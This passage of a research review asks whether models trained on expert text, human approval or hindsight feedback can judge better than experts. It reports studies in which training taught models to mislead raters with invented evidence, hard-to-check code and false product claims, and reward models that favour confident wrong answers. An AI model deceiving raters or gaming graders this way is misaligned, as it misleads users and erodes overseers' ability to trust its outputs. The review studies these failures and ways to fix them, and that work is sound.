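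Armstrong points out that consistency can therefore make decisions worse. Academic reviewers, for example, tend to reject surprising findings, so a researcher who has one stands a better chance if the reviewers are inconsistent. He also reports a reanalysis of four studies in which a formula that gave every cue equal weight did better than formulas that copied the judges' weights. Experts may mostly contribute knowledge of which facts matter and in which direction. A language model could probably learn that quite well from text, even if the same text taught it to weigh the facts badly. Where outcome data exist, Armstrong advises fitting a formula to them instead of to the experts' decisions.

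Language models often make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. (As with Goldberg's best psychologist, one needs the answers to know which model that is.) At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded many correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency in other tests, especially among the more accurate models. Asking several models is therefore a poor substitute for asking people whose mistakes are independent. The models' shared errors may not come from the writers they learned from, since developers also train their models in similar ways.

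Shared error also makes calibration harder. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will favour the right answer in a typical case, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the judges share a misconception, 90% of them may agree on a wrong answer. A model could therefore learn exactly what share of doctors would send a patient home and still not know how likely that patient is to return. To turn a share of opinion into a probability, someone has to check how often that kind of opinion has been right.

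### Choosing which expert to copy

Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to surpass its sources. It can follow each expert on the subjects that expert knows, rather than giving everyone an equal vote. This works if people write more about what they understand, as when lawyers write most of the text about contracts. With two experts, the one more likely to have written about a question must also, on average, be more likely to be right about it. The model doesn't need to see outcomes, because the amount people write about a subject indicates their competence.

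This is probably a large part of why language models know so much. But the condition may not hold for judgment. Tetlock's political experts were no better at forecasting in their own field than outside it, so a model that deferred to the specialist on each country would have gained nothing. Court judges write nearly all sentencing decisions, and judging is one of the professions in which experience seems to bring little skill.

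Abreu and colleagues also describe models that combine what different experts know. In their example, answering a question requires two facts, and each of two experts knows only one. In the landfill case, a geologist's report on sandy soil and a manufacturer's notes on clay liners might together imply a leak that neither writer foresaw. A copy could be better than its sources in this way even if they had never made a mistake. But the facts it combines have to be true, and somebody must have learned about the liners by seeing what happened to them.

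### Recovering what experts cannot put into words

Experts' explanations leave out much of what they know, as with the neonatal nurses, but a model trained on their decisions might still learn it.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with mathematics tutoring. They gave 320 tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. They asked the model to describe how the experts think. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers had written after interviewing four expert tutors.

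GPT-4o then replied to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, replies based on its own guide scored about 0.25 points higher than those based on the interviews, and about 0.7 points higher than the experts' own replies. In a second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies. Without a guide, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts'. The gap shrank to 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews and disappeared with GPT-4o's guide.

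These results suggest that a model can find patterns in expert decisions that the experts leave out, but they are much weaker evidence that it surpassed the experts' judgment. GPT-4o scored the replies on how useful, caring and (in the first experiment) human they seemed. Other language models gave similar results, and experienced tutors helped to check the scoring, but nobody measured whether the children learned more. The advantage over the interview guide was clearest for caring and was not statistically significant for usefulness in either experiment. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and to end with encouragement, and a rater may reward such phrases whether or not they help students with fractions.

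The researchers had also labelled the replies that came from experts, so GPT-4o did not have to identify them. Goldberg found that step impossible without the diagnoses.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A better test would use decisions whose outcomes are known but hidden from the copy. A hospital could ask its doctors, at each discharge, for the probability that the patient will return within 30 days. Researchers could then train one model on the notes and the doctors' estimates, and another on the same notes and the actual readmissions. They would compare both models' predictions for later patients with those of the typical doctor and the best doctor. They would need to choose the best doctor using earlier patients, because whoever scored highest on the later ones might just have been lucky.

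The difference between the two models would measure how much the outcomes add. Researchers could also vary the number of doctors whose estimates they use. If the copy kept improving as they added doctors, the doctors' errors would be largely independent, and a model trained on enough decisions might come close to the one trained on outcomes. If the copy stopped improving after ten doctors and still fell well short of that model, as the figures for Goldberg's psychologists suggest it would, the doctors would share the remaining error, and more discharge decisions would not correct it.

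## Whether training on approval teaches a model to be right or to sound right

After a model learns to imitate text, developers usually train it further on what people approve of, and approval depends partly on how an answer sounds. Experts tend to write fluently, put things in a sensible order and use the right vocabulary. A model can learn these habits much more easily than it can learn what experts know.

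Nearly every discharge note gives a model practice with the usual headings, abbreviations and even tone, but few notes show whether the decision was right. Raters also find style easier to judge than correctness. They can see within seconds that a plan is well written, but they may need a reference book to spot a wrong dose.

How much this matters depends on how many errors raters catch. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, notices the error 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the more polished answer. A polished wrong answer then beats a plain right one 70% of the time. If the rater notices 80% of errors, the polished wrong answer wins only 20% of the time. If both answers are equally polished and the first rater guesses when unsure, the right one wins 65% of the time. Approval therefore rewards being right somewhat even when raters are poor at checking, but polish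 counts for more than correctness once they miss more than half of the errors.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how much style can raise people's ratings of a model. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

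Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. The largest model answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT got 31%. The style changed quickly, with the share of answers in an authoritative tone rising from 57% before training to 99% after the first 20 million pieces of text. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT itself on a second try (83%). In one example, a copy gives a completely wrong explanation of a machine learning method, using the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT.

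The experiment shows that raters can overlook a large gap in knowledge, but it can't show what approval teaches, because nobody trained these models on approval. The raters were crowd workers without special expertise, and the researchers had left out programming questions because such raters could not check them reliably.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested approval training directly. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average). They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for each task, using automatic graders in place of human raters.

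The researchers then asked people to judge answers the models had given before and after the training, using 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes for each and could run the program on their own tests. None of the judges knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

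| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of people's votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment, where readers went from catching 59% of the errors to catching 35%, and by 18.3 points in programming. The models hardly became more accurate. So polish can make raters miss more errors, as well as win over raters who have already missed one.

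After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its argument consistent, where the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code. One of its programs passed every test that the programmer judging it thought of, but only 26.8% of the full set. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazy.

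The raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, so the results apply to hurried raters. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed graders caused the problem.

### A grader that never saw the story

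The graders had a worse flaw than the paper disclosed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the automatic graders in the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The model did receive the passage, but it was cut so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases it didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the answer and the graders couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

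Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used chatbot votes, but gave the full passage to both the grader and the model. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from the full passage. A reward based on people's preferences had taught the model to be right, because the grader could now check the argument against the full passage.

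They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming result also seems less affected, although the model's problem description was cut off in about a third of cases. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to check an answer against its source.

The original experiment is now weak evidence about chatbots that answer questions their raters can check, but it may be more relevant to judgment. A rater who approves a discharge plan is much like a grader without the passage, because the outcome that would show whether the plan was right hasn't happened yet. The comparison isn't exact, because a patient's chart gives the model some evidence about whether the patient will return, whereas a cut passage often contained nothing useful.

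### Whether graders still reward style

People's ratings still seem to depend on things they don't mention when asked what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from late 2023, in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models. On average, the participants had rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings of the answers were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals as to rough text measures of the qualities they said they valued. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show that people preferred wrong ones.

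Reward models, the programs that stand in for raters during training, allow a more direct test. The benchmark RM-Bench gives each question good and bad answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting (*AdaJudge*, 2026). In the hardest comparisons, the bad answer is more detailed than the good one or has formatting that the good one lacks. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that even the best of nearly 40 reward models had trouble beating chance on such comparisons.

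Some more recent reward models do little better. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *BiasReducer* that five of them picked the better answer in 52.5% of the hardest comparisons on average, where guessing would give 50%. The average was only 33% on a second set, built from people's votes so that style favored the answer people liked less. These reward models seem to have learned people's taste for style and exaggerated it. Liu and colleagues raised the two averages to 60.8% and about 51% by editing only the last step of each model's calculation.

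Confident wording has a similar effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. All five reward models they tested, including the one then leading a major benchmark, scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to stop hedging, whether or not its answers were likely to be right.

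The researchers then removed the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. After this change, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they had originally got right and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. The models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which their bias toward confident wording had hidden.

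AI graders do much better with an answer key. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that without one, they tend to give too much credit to wrong answers. In a test on questions about legislation, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a grader the official answers. Human checkers judged 28% of the graded answers to be wrong, and the grader passed only about one in thirty of those. If anything, it was too strict, failing 15% of the answers that the humans judged correct.

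*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several models took a harder legal test, the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which candidates draft a judgment. The examiners thought the style and language were exceptionally good. But none of the models wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and some cited statutes that don't exist. The examiners could see these faults because they knew the law, but a client without that knowledge or an answer key might miss them.

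### Whether a confident model is more often right

A confident tone would do less harm if models were more confident when they were right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether they are. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

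Four models that answered without reasoning first stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 51 to 68% of pairs. The probabilities the models assigned internally to the answer options did better, at 62 to 80%. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 13 to 20 points. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. The experiments don't identify which stage of training causes this.

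Results reported by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models' overconfidence may come from how they present themselves. For one group of wrong answers, models gave confidence close to zero when the answer appeared to come from the user, but up to 60% when it appeared to be their own. They apparently had enough information to reject these answers but still expressed confidence in them.

More capable models can have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's answer and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right (a correlation of 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when wrong. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence was close to 88% almost every time. This is one narrow and rather odd task, and models that do badly on it may do better on others.

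The leading models in the medical triage study described earlier ranked cases well, though most were poorly calibrated. They estimated what a patient needed, whereas the models in these experiments rated their own answers. A developer who wants useful probabilities may do better to ask a model about the patient than about its own answer.

### When style is a fair guide

Raters have some reason to pay attention to style. A doctor who understands a case usually writes a clearer note about it, and a longer answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step. Trying to remove the influence of style can also go wrong. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length instead and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

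The 2023 results on imitation may also reflect the weakness of the models more than a limit of imitation. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model improved accuracy steadily, while adding more of ChatGPT's answers did not. Their explanation is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. A model that knows little can copy only the tone of the answers, but one that already knows a good deal of medicine may learn from a doctor's answers how to apply it. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked even for the small models. After training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the largest of them raised its score from 20% to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31%.

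Style may also matter less once every model writes well. In the earlier example, the right answer won 65% of comparisons between equally polished answers. If a model already writes well, further approval training might therefore mostly reward being right, unless the model also gets better at hiding its errors.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Trainers can also reward a model for admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer *y* and its confidence *q* that the answer was right, and used the reward

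*R* = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²,

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims 95% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 × (1 − 0.05²) − 0.7 × 0.95² = −0.33. If it admits to 30%, the expected reward is 0.09. Under the usual reward, which counts only right answers, it would expect 0.3 in both cases and have no reason to be honest.

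The point for a right answer is necessary too. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. With both parts, a model that has a chance *c* of being right and says so expects *c*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. (This is the same expected reward that led Chandak and colleagues' model to answer "Unknown" so often.)

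Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. With the usual reward, it answered 63.0% of test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, the figures were 62.1% and 0.03. The model's confidence was also higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 69% of pairs, compared with 50%, or chance, under the usual reward, so it had not simply lowered its confidence on every answer.

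Some of this improvement carried over to six other sets of questions, where calibration error averaged 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the usual one. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model trained with the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped much less, reducing calibration error on the original type of question from 0.37 to 0.34.

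This reward requires known answers, which recorded outcomes provide when a model is fine-tuned for forecasting. When no outcome is available, a trainer needs a substitute, such as a simulated outcome (a method called RLHS) or the citations a research paper later receives.

### A test that separates the two explanations

RM-Bench already includes comparisons between answers in the same style, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes these as the benchmark's normal difficulty. Researchers could apply the same idea to judgment by using hospital discharges whose outcomes they know but the raters don't.

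Researchers would first test whether the doctors who rate the recommendations favor the more accurate ones. For each of several thousand past patients, the doctors would choose between two recommendations with the same length, layout and tone but different probabilities of readmission, such as 5% and 40%. The probabilities they choose should have a better Brier score overall than the ones they reject. If they don't, a model can't learn anything about readmission from the doctors' approval.

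The researchers would then train a model on doctors' approval and compare its recommendations for new patients before and after training. Suppose the approval rate rises from 50% to 70%. A separate program could rewrite the old recommendations in the new style, leaving the probabilities and reasons unchanged. If doctors approve 68% of the rewritten versions, the change in style accounts for 18 of the 20 points. If they approve only 52%, most of the gain came from changes in content.

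Doctors might be wrong to prefer the new content, so the researchers would also use the Brier score to compare the probabilities with actual readmissions. If approval rose because of the content but the Brier score stayed the same, the model would have learned the doctors' shared opinions, including their mistakes.

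## Whether showing what happened afterwards improves what a model learns

A trainer could wait to see how a discharge plan worked out, show the rater the result, and only then ask for a rating. This is one form of hindsight labelling, which means labelling a past decision, answer or attempt based on what followed. In the other form, when an agent (a model that takes actions, such as searching websites) fails at its assigned task, the trainer works out what it did achieve and records the attempt as a success at that goal instead.

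### Rating a chatbot's advice after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the first form in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They invented three services in which a chatbot advises customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each customer has one firm requirement and three options to choose from. A table lists each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The chatbot can see the table, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

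A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and then judged which shop gave better service. It based this judgment on the conversations alone when giving immediate feedback, but was first told whether its purchase met the requirement when giving feedback with hindsight. For each service, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and used them to train chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

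A score called true utility measures how well the customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. Two sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475, and the table didn't specify whether a third, at $953, could. Buying the $1,475 set would score 1, and buying the $1,807 set would score 0.82. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight said the third set's 3D capability was not specified, and the customer bought the $1,475 set.

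As training on immediate feedback went on, customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. The smaller shopping chatbot ended up with these scores:

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

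On average, the first chatbot's customers would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement.

The researchers then tried two of the chatbots on 200 people, each of whom considered one imaginary purchase. The participants chose questions from a short menu, read answers the chatbot had written in advance, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted returns as regret.

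| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so honesty barely hurt first impressions. The simulated customers, by contrast, had been much less satisfied with honest service. But nobody spent their own money, and a missing feature is an unusually clear consequence.

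Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the larger chatbot's average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 44% to 50% with hindsight feedback and fell to 43% with immediate feedback.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what the customer believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is how well they turn out on average according to a separate model of the world. Leaving out the time subscripts, the paper defines them as

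V⃗ = E[EU(*s*, *z*ᴴ; *θ*ᴴ)], with *s* drawn from *b*ᴴ(· | *z*ᴴ)

V⃖ = E[EU(*s*, *z*ᴴ; *θ*ᴴ)], with *s* drawn from *P*ᵂ(· | *z*ᵂ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as which televisions can play 3D films. The customer's state of mind after the conversation is *z*ᴴ, and the customer's preferences are *θ*ᴴ. EU is the expected utility of what the customer does next, and E is an average over possible states of the world. The two lines differ only in the source of *s*, which is the customer's beliefs, *b*ᴴ, in the first line and the world model *P*ᵂ with its own information, *z*ᵂ, in the second. The chatbot can influence the customer's beliefs.

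Suppose a misleading answer leaves the customer 95% sure that the $953 set plays 3D films. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. If an honest answer leaves the customer 95% sure of the $1,475 set, the foresight value of buying that set is also 0.90. So immediate feedback doesn't reward the honest answer more than the misleading one, and it rewards the misleading one more if customers are happier with a lower price. But if the world model gives the claim about the $953 set a 10% chance of being true, the hindsight value of buying that set is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

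### What a simulated result can teach

In these experiments, a language model simulated the outcomes used to correct the chatbot. This worked because the chatbot could already see the facts it needed in the table, and simulating an outcome mostly meant checking whether the chosen product had the required feature. The chatbot learned to tell customers what was in the table. The scores support this reading. Compared with training on immediate feedback, training with the larger model's simulations raised true utility by 0.89, and training with simulations from the chatbot's own model raised it by 0.83, so almost all of the gain came without a more knowledgeable simulator.

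Simulated outcomes can't supply knowledge of the world that the simulator lacks. Suppose 30% of patients with some condition return to hospital within a month, but only 15% do in the simulations. A model trained on these simulations will predict a rate near 15%, and more simulations will only bring it closer to that wrong figure. A small model could still learn something from a larger simulator trained on more text, or from one that draws on knowledge the small model has but doesn't normally use. But to correct the rate to 30%, someone has to check what happened to real patients, just as trainers check real outcomes in forecasting fine-tuning.

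Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator are fairly harmless because they don't depend on what the chatbot says to the customer. This is true if the simulator doesn't read the conversation, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly treats refurbished laptops as lasting as long as new ones, a chatbot that steers customers towards refurbished laptops will get excellent hindsight ratings. The better training works, the more the chatbot will exploit such errors.

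Bad advice can also look successful when only part of the result is shown. In one case that the researchers report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust, so the purchase looked like a success. In this report's terms, the customer saw the outcome of the advice but not its consequence, which was spending $180 more than necessary. The simulated customers used in training had also learned only about the item they bought, not the alternatives. The researchers also tried giving customers full information about every option, which is easy when the options are listed in a table but much harder when the decisions are about patients.

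### Turning a failure into a success at something else

An agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven suppliers and return one slightly above it. The agent has failed, but its comparison is sound. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reuses such attempts by adapting Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. One language model lists what the agent achieved and writes a new request that the attempt would have satisfied, perhaps with a higher price limit. A model from another developer checks that the attempt satisfies the new request. The agent then trains on the original steps, unchanged, as an example of how to fulfil that request.

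Ding tested this on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The training data included 3,000 failed attempts and 500 successful ones, and the two models accepted new requests for 71.5% of the failures. Training on these relabelled failures and the successes led to completing 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points more of the new tasks than training on the successes alone. Training on the same failures without relabelling them gave results 12 to 13 points lower, so the new labels mattered more than the extra data. Human raters agreed with about 97% of the new labels, and relabelling everything cost about $3.

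Relabelling suits tasks like these because an agent that repeats the same search will usually find the same supplier. The outcome of a hospital discharge is less predictable. If a patient was readmitted, a trainer could relabel the record as a successful example of how to get a patient readmitted, and the label would fit what happened. But most patients discharged in the same way may have stayed well, in which case the model would learn a method that rarely works.

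### Dividing the credit among many steps

A result usually follows a long series of actions. GRPO, the method that most forecasting fine-tuning uses, gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit, including the pointless ones. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, reassess each action once the final result is known to the trainer. Their method, HCAPO, starts from the ratio

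*ρ* = *h*(action | situation, final result) / *π*(action | situation),

where *π* is the probability that the agent takes the action in that situation and *h* is the probability that it took the action, given how things ended. By Bayes' rule, this equals the chance of the result after that action divided by the chance of the result overall. If an agent succeeds in 40% of all attempts from some point, but in 80% of those in which it opens the fridge, the ratio for opening the fridge is 2.

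Measuring *h* properly would take many attempts from the same point. Tan and colleagues instead add the final result to the model's prompt and recompute the probability of each action it took. In place of *π*, they use the average of these new probabilities over the same attempt, and divide each action's new probability by it.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the comparison that HCAPO leaves out, by dividing each action's score with the result in the prompt by its score without it. Suppose an agent has to cool a tomato and succeeds. Without the result, the model gives "open the fridge" a score of 0.2 and "look around" a score of 0.6. With the result, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 2.5 and 1, and dividing them by their average gives weights of 1.43 and 0.57, so opening the fridge gets most of the credit. HCAPO uses only the scores with the result, so it would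 give looking around the larger weight (1.09 against 0.91), merely because the agent often does that anyway.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE completed 96% of the tasks in a simulated household, compared with 87% for HCAPO and 78% for GRPO. On a simulated shopping site, it completed 79%, or 76% without the comparison, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. HCAPO's advantage over GRPO is less certain. On the shopping site, Tan and colleagues reported 68.5% for HCAPO and 56.8% for GRPO, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi cite 71.4% for GRPO. HCAPO did shorten the average attempt on that site from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

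Both methods rely on the model's assessment of its own actions after it has seen the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their weights show relevance, not causal contribution, and they leave open how the weights relate to an action's actual usefulness. Both methods also cancel any reduction in credit for a single action when the attempt as a whole succeeded, so a poor action in a successful attempt keeps its credit.

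### What knowing the result does to a judge

People who know how an event ended also find it hard to judge how likely that ending was beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some students were first told that one of the endings had happened, which was often false. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, students rated an ending 10.8 percentage points more likely when they were told it had happened. The effect was still 9.2 points among other students who were told an ending but had to answer as if they hadn't been.

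The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought had mattered. Those told of a British victory gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, and those told of a Gurkha victory gave it less. In HCAPO and RELACE, a model makes a worryingly similar judgment, though this doesn't prove that models make the same mistake. Fischhoff argued that the bias keeps people from learning from the past, because someone who isn't surprised by a result sees no need to revise the beliefs that failed to predict it.

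The evidence for the effect is mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one successful replication of the study, from 2021, and two failed ones.

People also make a related mistake, outcome bias, in which they judge a decision by its result even when they know the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 0.85 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 if they read that the man had died. In another case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated this choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5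 when he lost.

Seven of the eight people asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect how a decision is judged, but those seven still let outcomes affect their ratings. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again. A rater who learns that a discharged patient came back will probably rate the decision to discharge them lower, even if it was right at the time.

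Judging a decision by its result is sometimes fair. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. A doctor who has examined a patient knows more than someone who only reads the notes. If one doctor's patients keep returning, the doctor may be missing signs that the notes don't record. A language model learning from notes usually has only the information a reader has, so results can teach it about the doctor's decisions as well as about the patients. But it needs a series of similar cases to learn this.

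### When a bad bet wins

Suppose 1,000 publishers each choose one book. Half reissue a classic and earn $10,000. The other half publish a first novel, which earns $100,000 one time in ten and loses $20,000 the rest of the time. The average result for a first novel is

0.1 × $100,000 − 0.9 × $20,000 = −$8,000.

About 50 of the first novels succeed, and those are the 50 most profitable decisions. A trainer who keeps only the most profitable decisions will have nothing but first novels. A model that copies those decisions will lose $8,000 a book on average when it could have earned $10,000. Collecting ten times as many decisions doesn't help, because the trainer will then have 500 lucky novels instead of 50.

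Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this fault in Decision Transformers, models that learn from past records which action goes with which result. To use one, a person specifies a good result and takes the action the model predicts. In the researchers' simplest test, one action always earned 1. Another earned 1 half the time but lost so much otherwise that it averaged −2.5. The records contained both actions equally often, so a third of the attempts that earned 1 had come from the gamble. A model asked to earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

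⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17.

The researchers stress that this happens no matter how much data the model has. Asking a language model to advise like a successful investor may have a similar effect, because many of the investors people call successful were lucky.

The remedy is to score each decision by the average result of similar decisions instead of its own result. First novels then score −$8,000 and reissues $10,000, so the 50 successes are no longer misleading. This takes a fair number of cases. A single first novel has a 10% chance of doing better than a reissue. With three, the chance that their average does better rises to 27%, because one success more than makes up for two failures. It falls to 7% with ten and to about 0.1% with fifty. The luck also has to be independent from case to case, as judges' errors do.

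Averaging outcomes also requires deciding which cases are similar. If a few editors can spot a promising first novel, averaging all first novels together hides their skill. If every novel is its own category, there is nothing to average. Paster and colleagues used one program to group attempts in which the agent behaved alike, and a second to predict what would happen next in each attempt. If knowing the group improves that prediction, the group contains information about luck, and training changes the grouping. On a scale where the best possible average is 1, the method raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling test, from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the number puzzle 2048.

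This problem didn't arise with the shopping chatbots, because a television either plays 3D films or doesn't. For decisions that involve luck, simulation has an advantage over a single real result, because a simulator can run the same discharge hundreds of times and show the rater the average. Hospital records can provide a similar average from real patients. The rater could read that 32 of 400 similar patients came back, rather than that this one did. That is 8%, just below the 9% threshold for keeping a patient in when a return is considered ten times as bad as a needless day in hospital. On those figures, sending the patient home was the right decision, even if the patient later came back.

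## How well models forecast, and what their record shows

Most forecasting results so far come from events that were already over when the models forecast them. Two public projects, ForecastBench and FutureEval, test AI systems on events that haven't happened yet and compare them with very good human forecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the humans on both. Many of these systems rely on general-purpose models that, as far as outsiders know, were not trained on the outcomes of events. Their record is therefore the strongest evidence that a model can acquire judgment without such training.

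### ForecastBench and the finding of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which collects probability forecasts on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the two kinds of question it uses.

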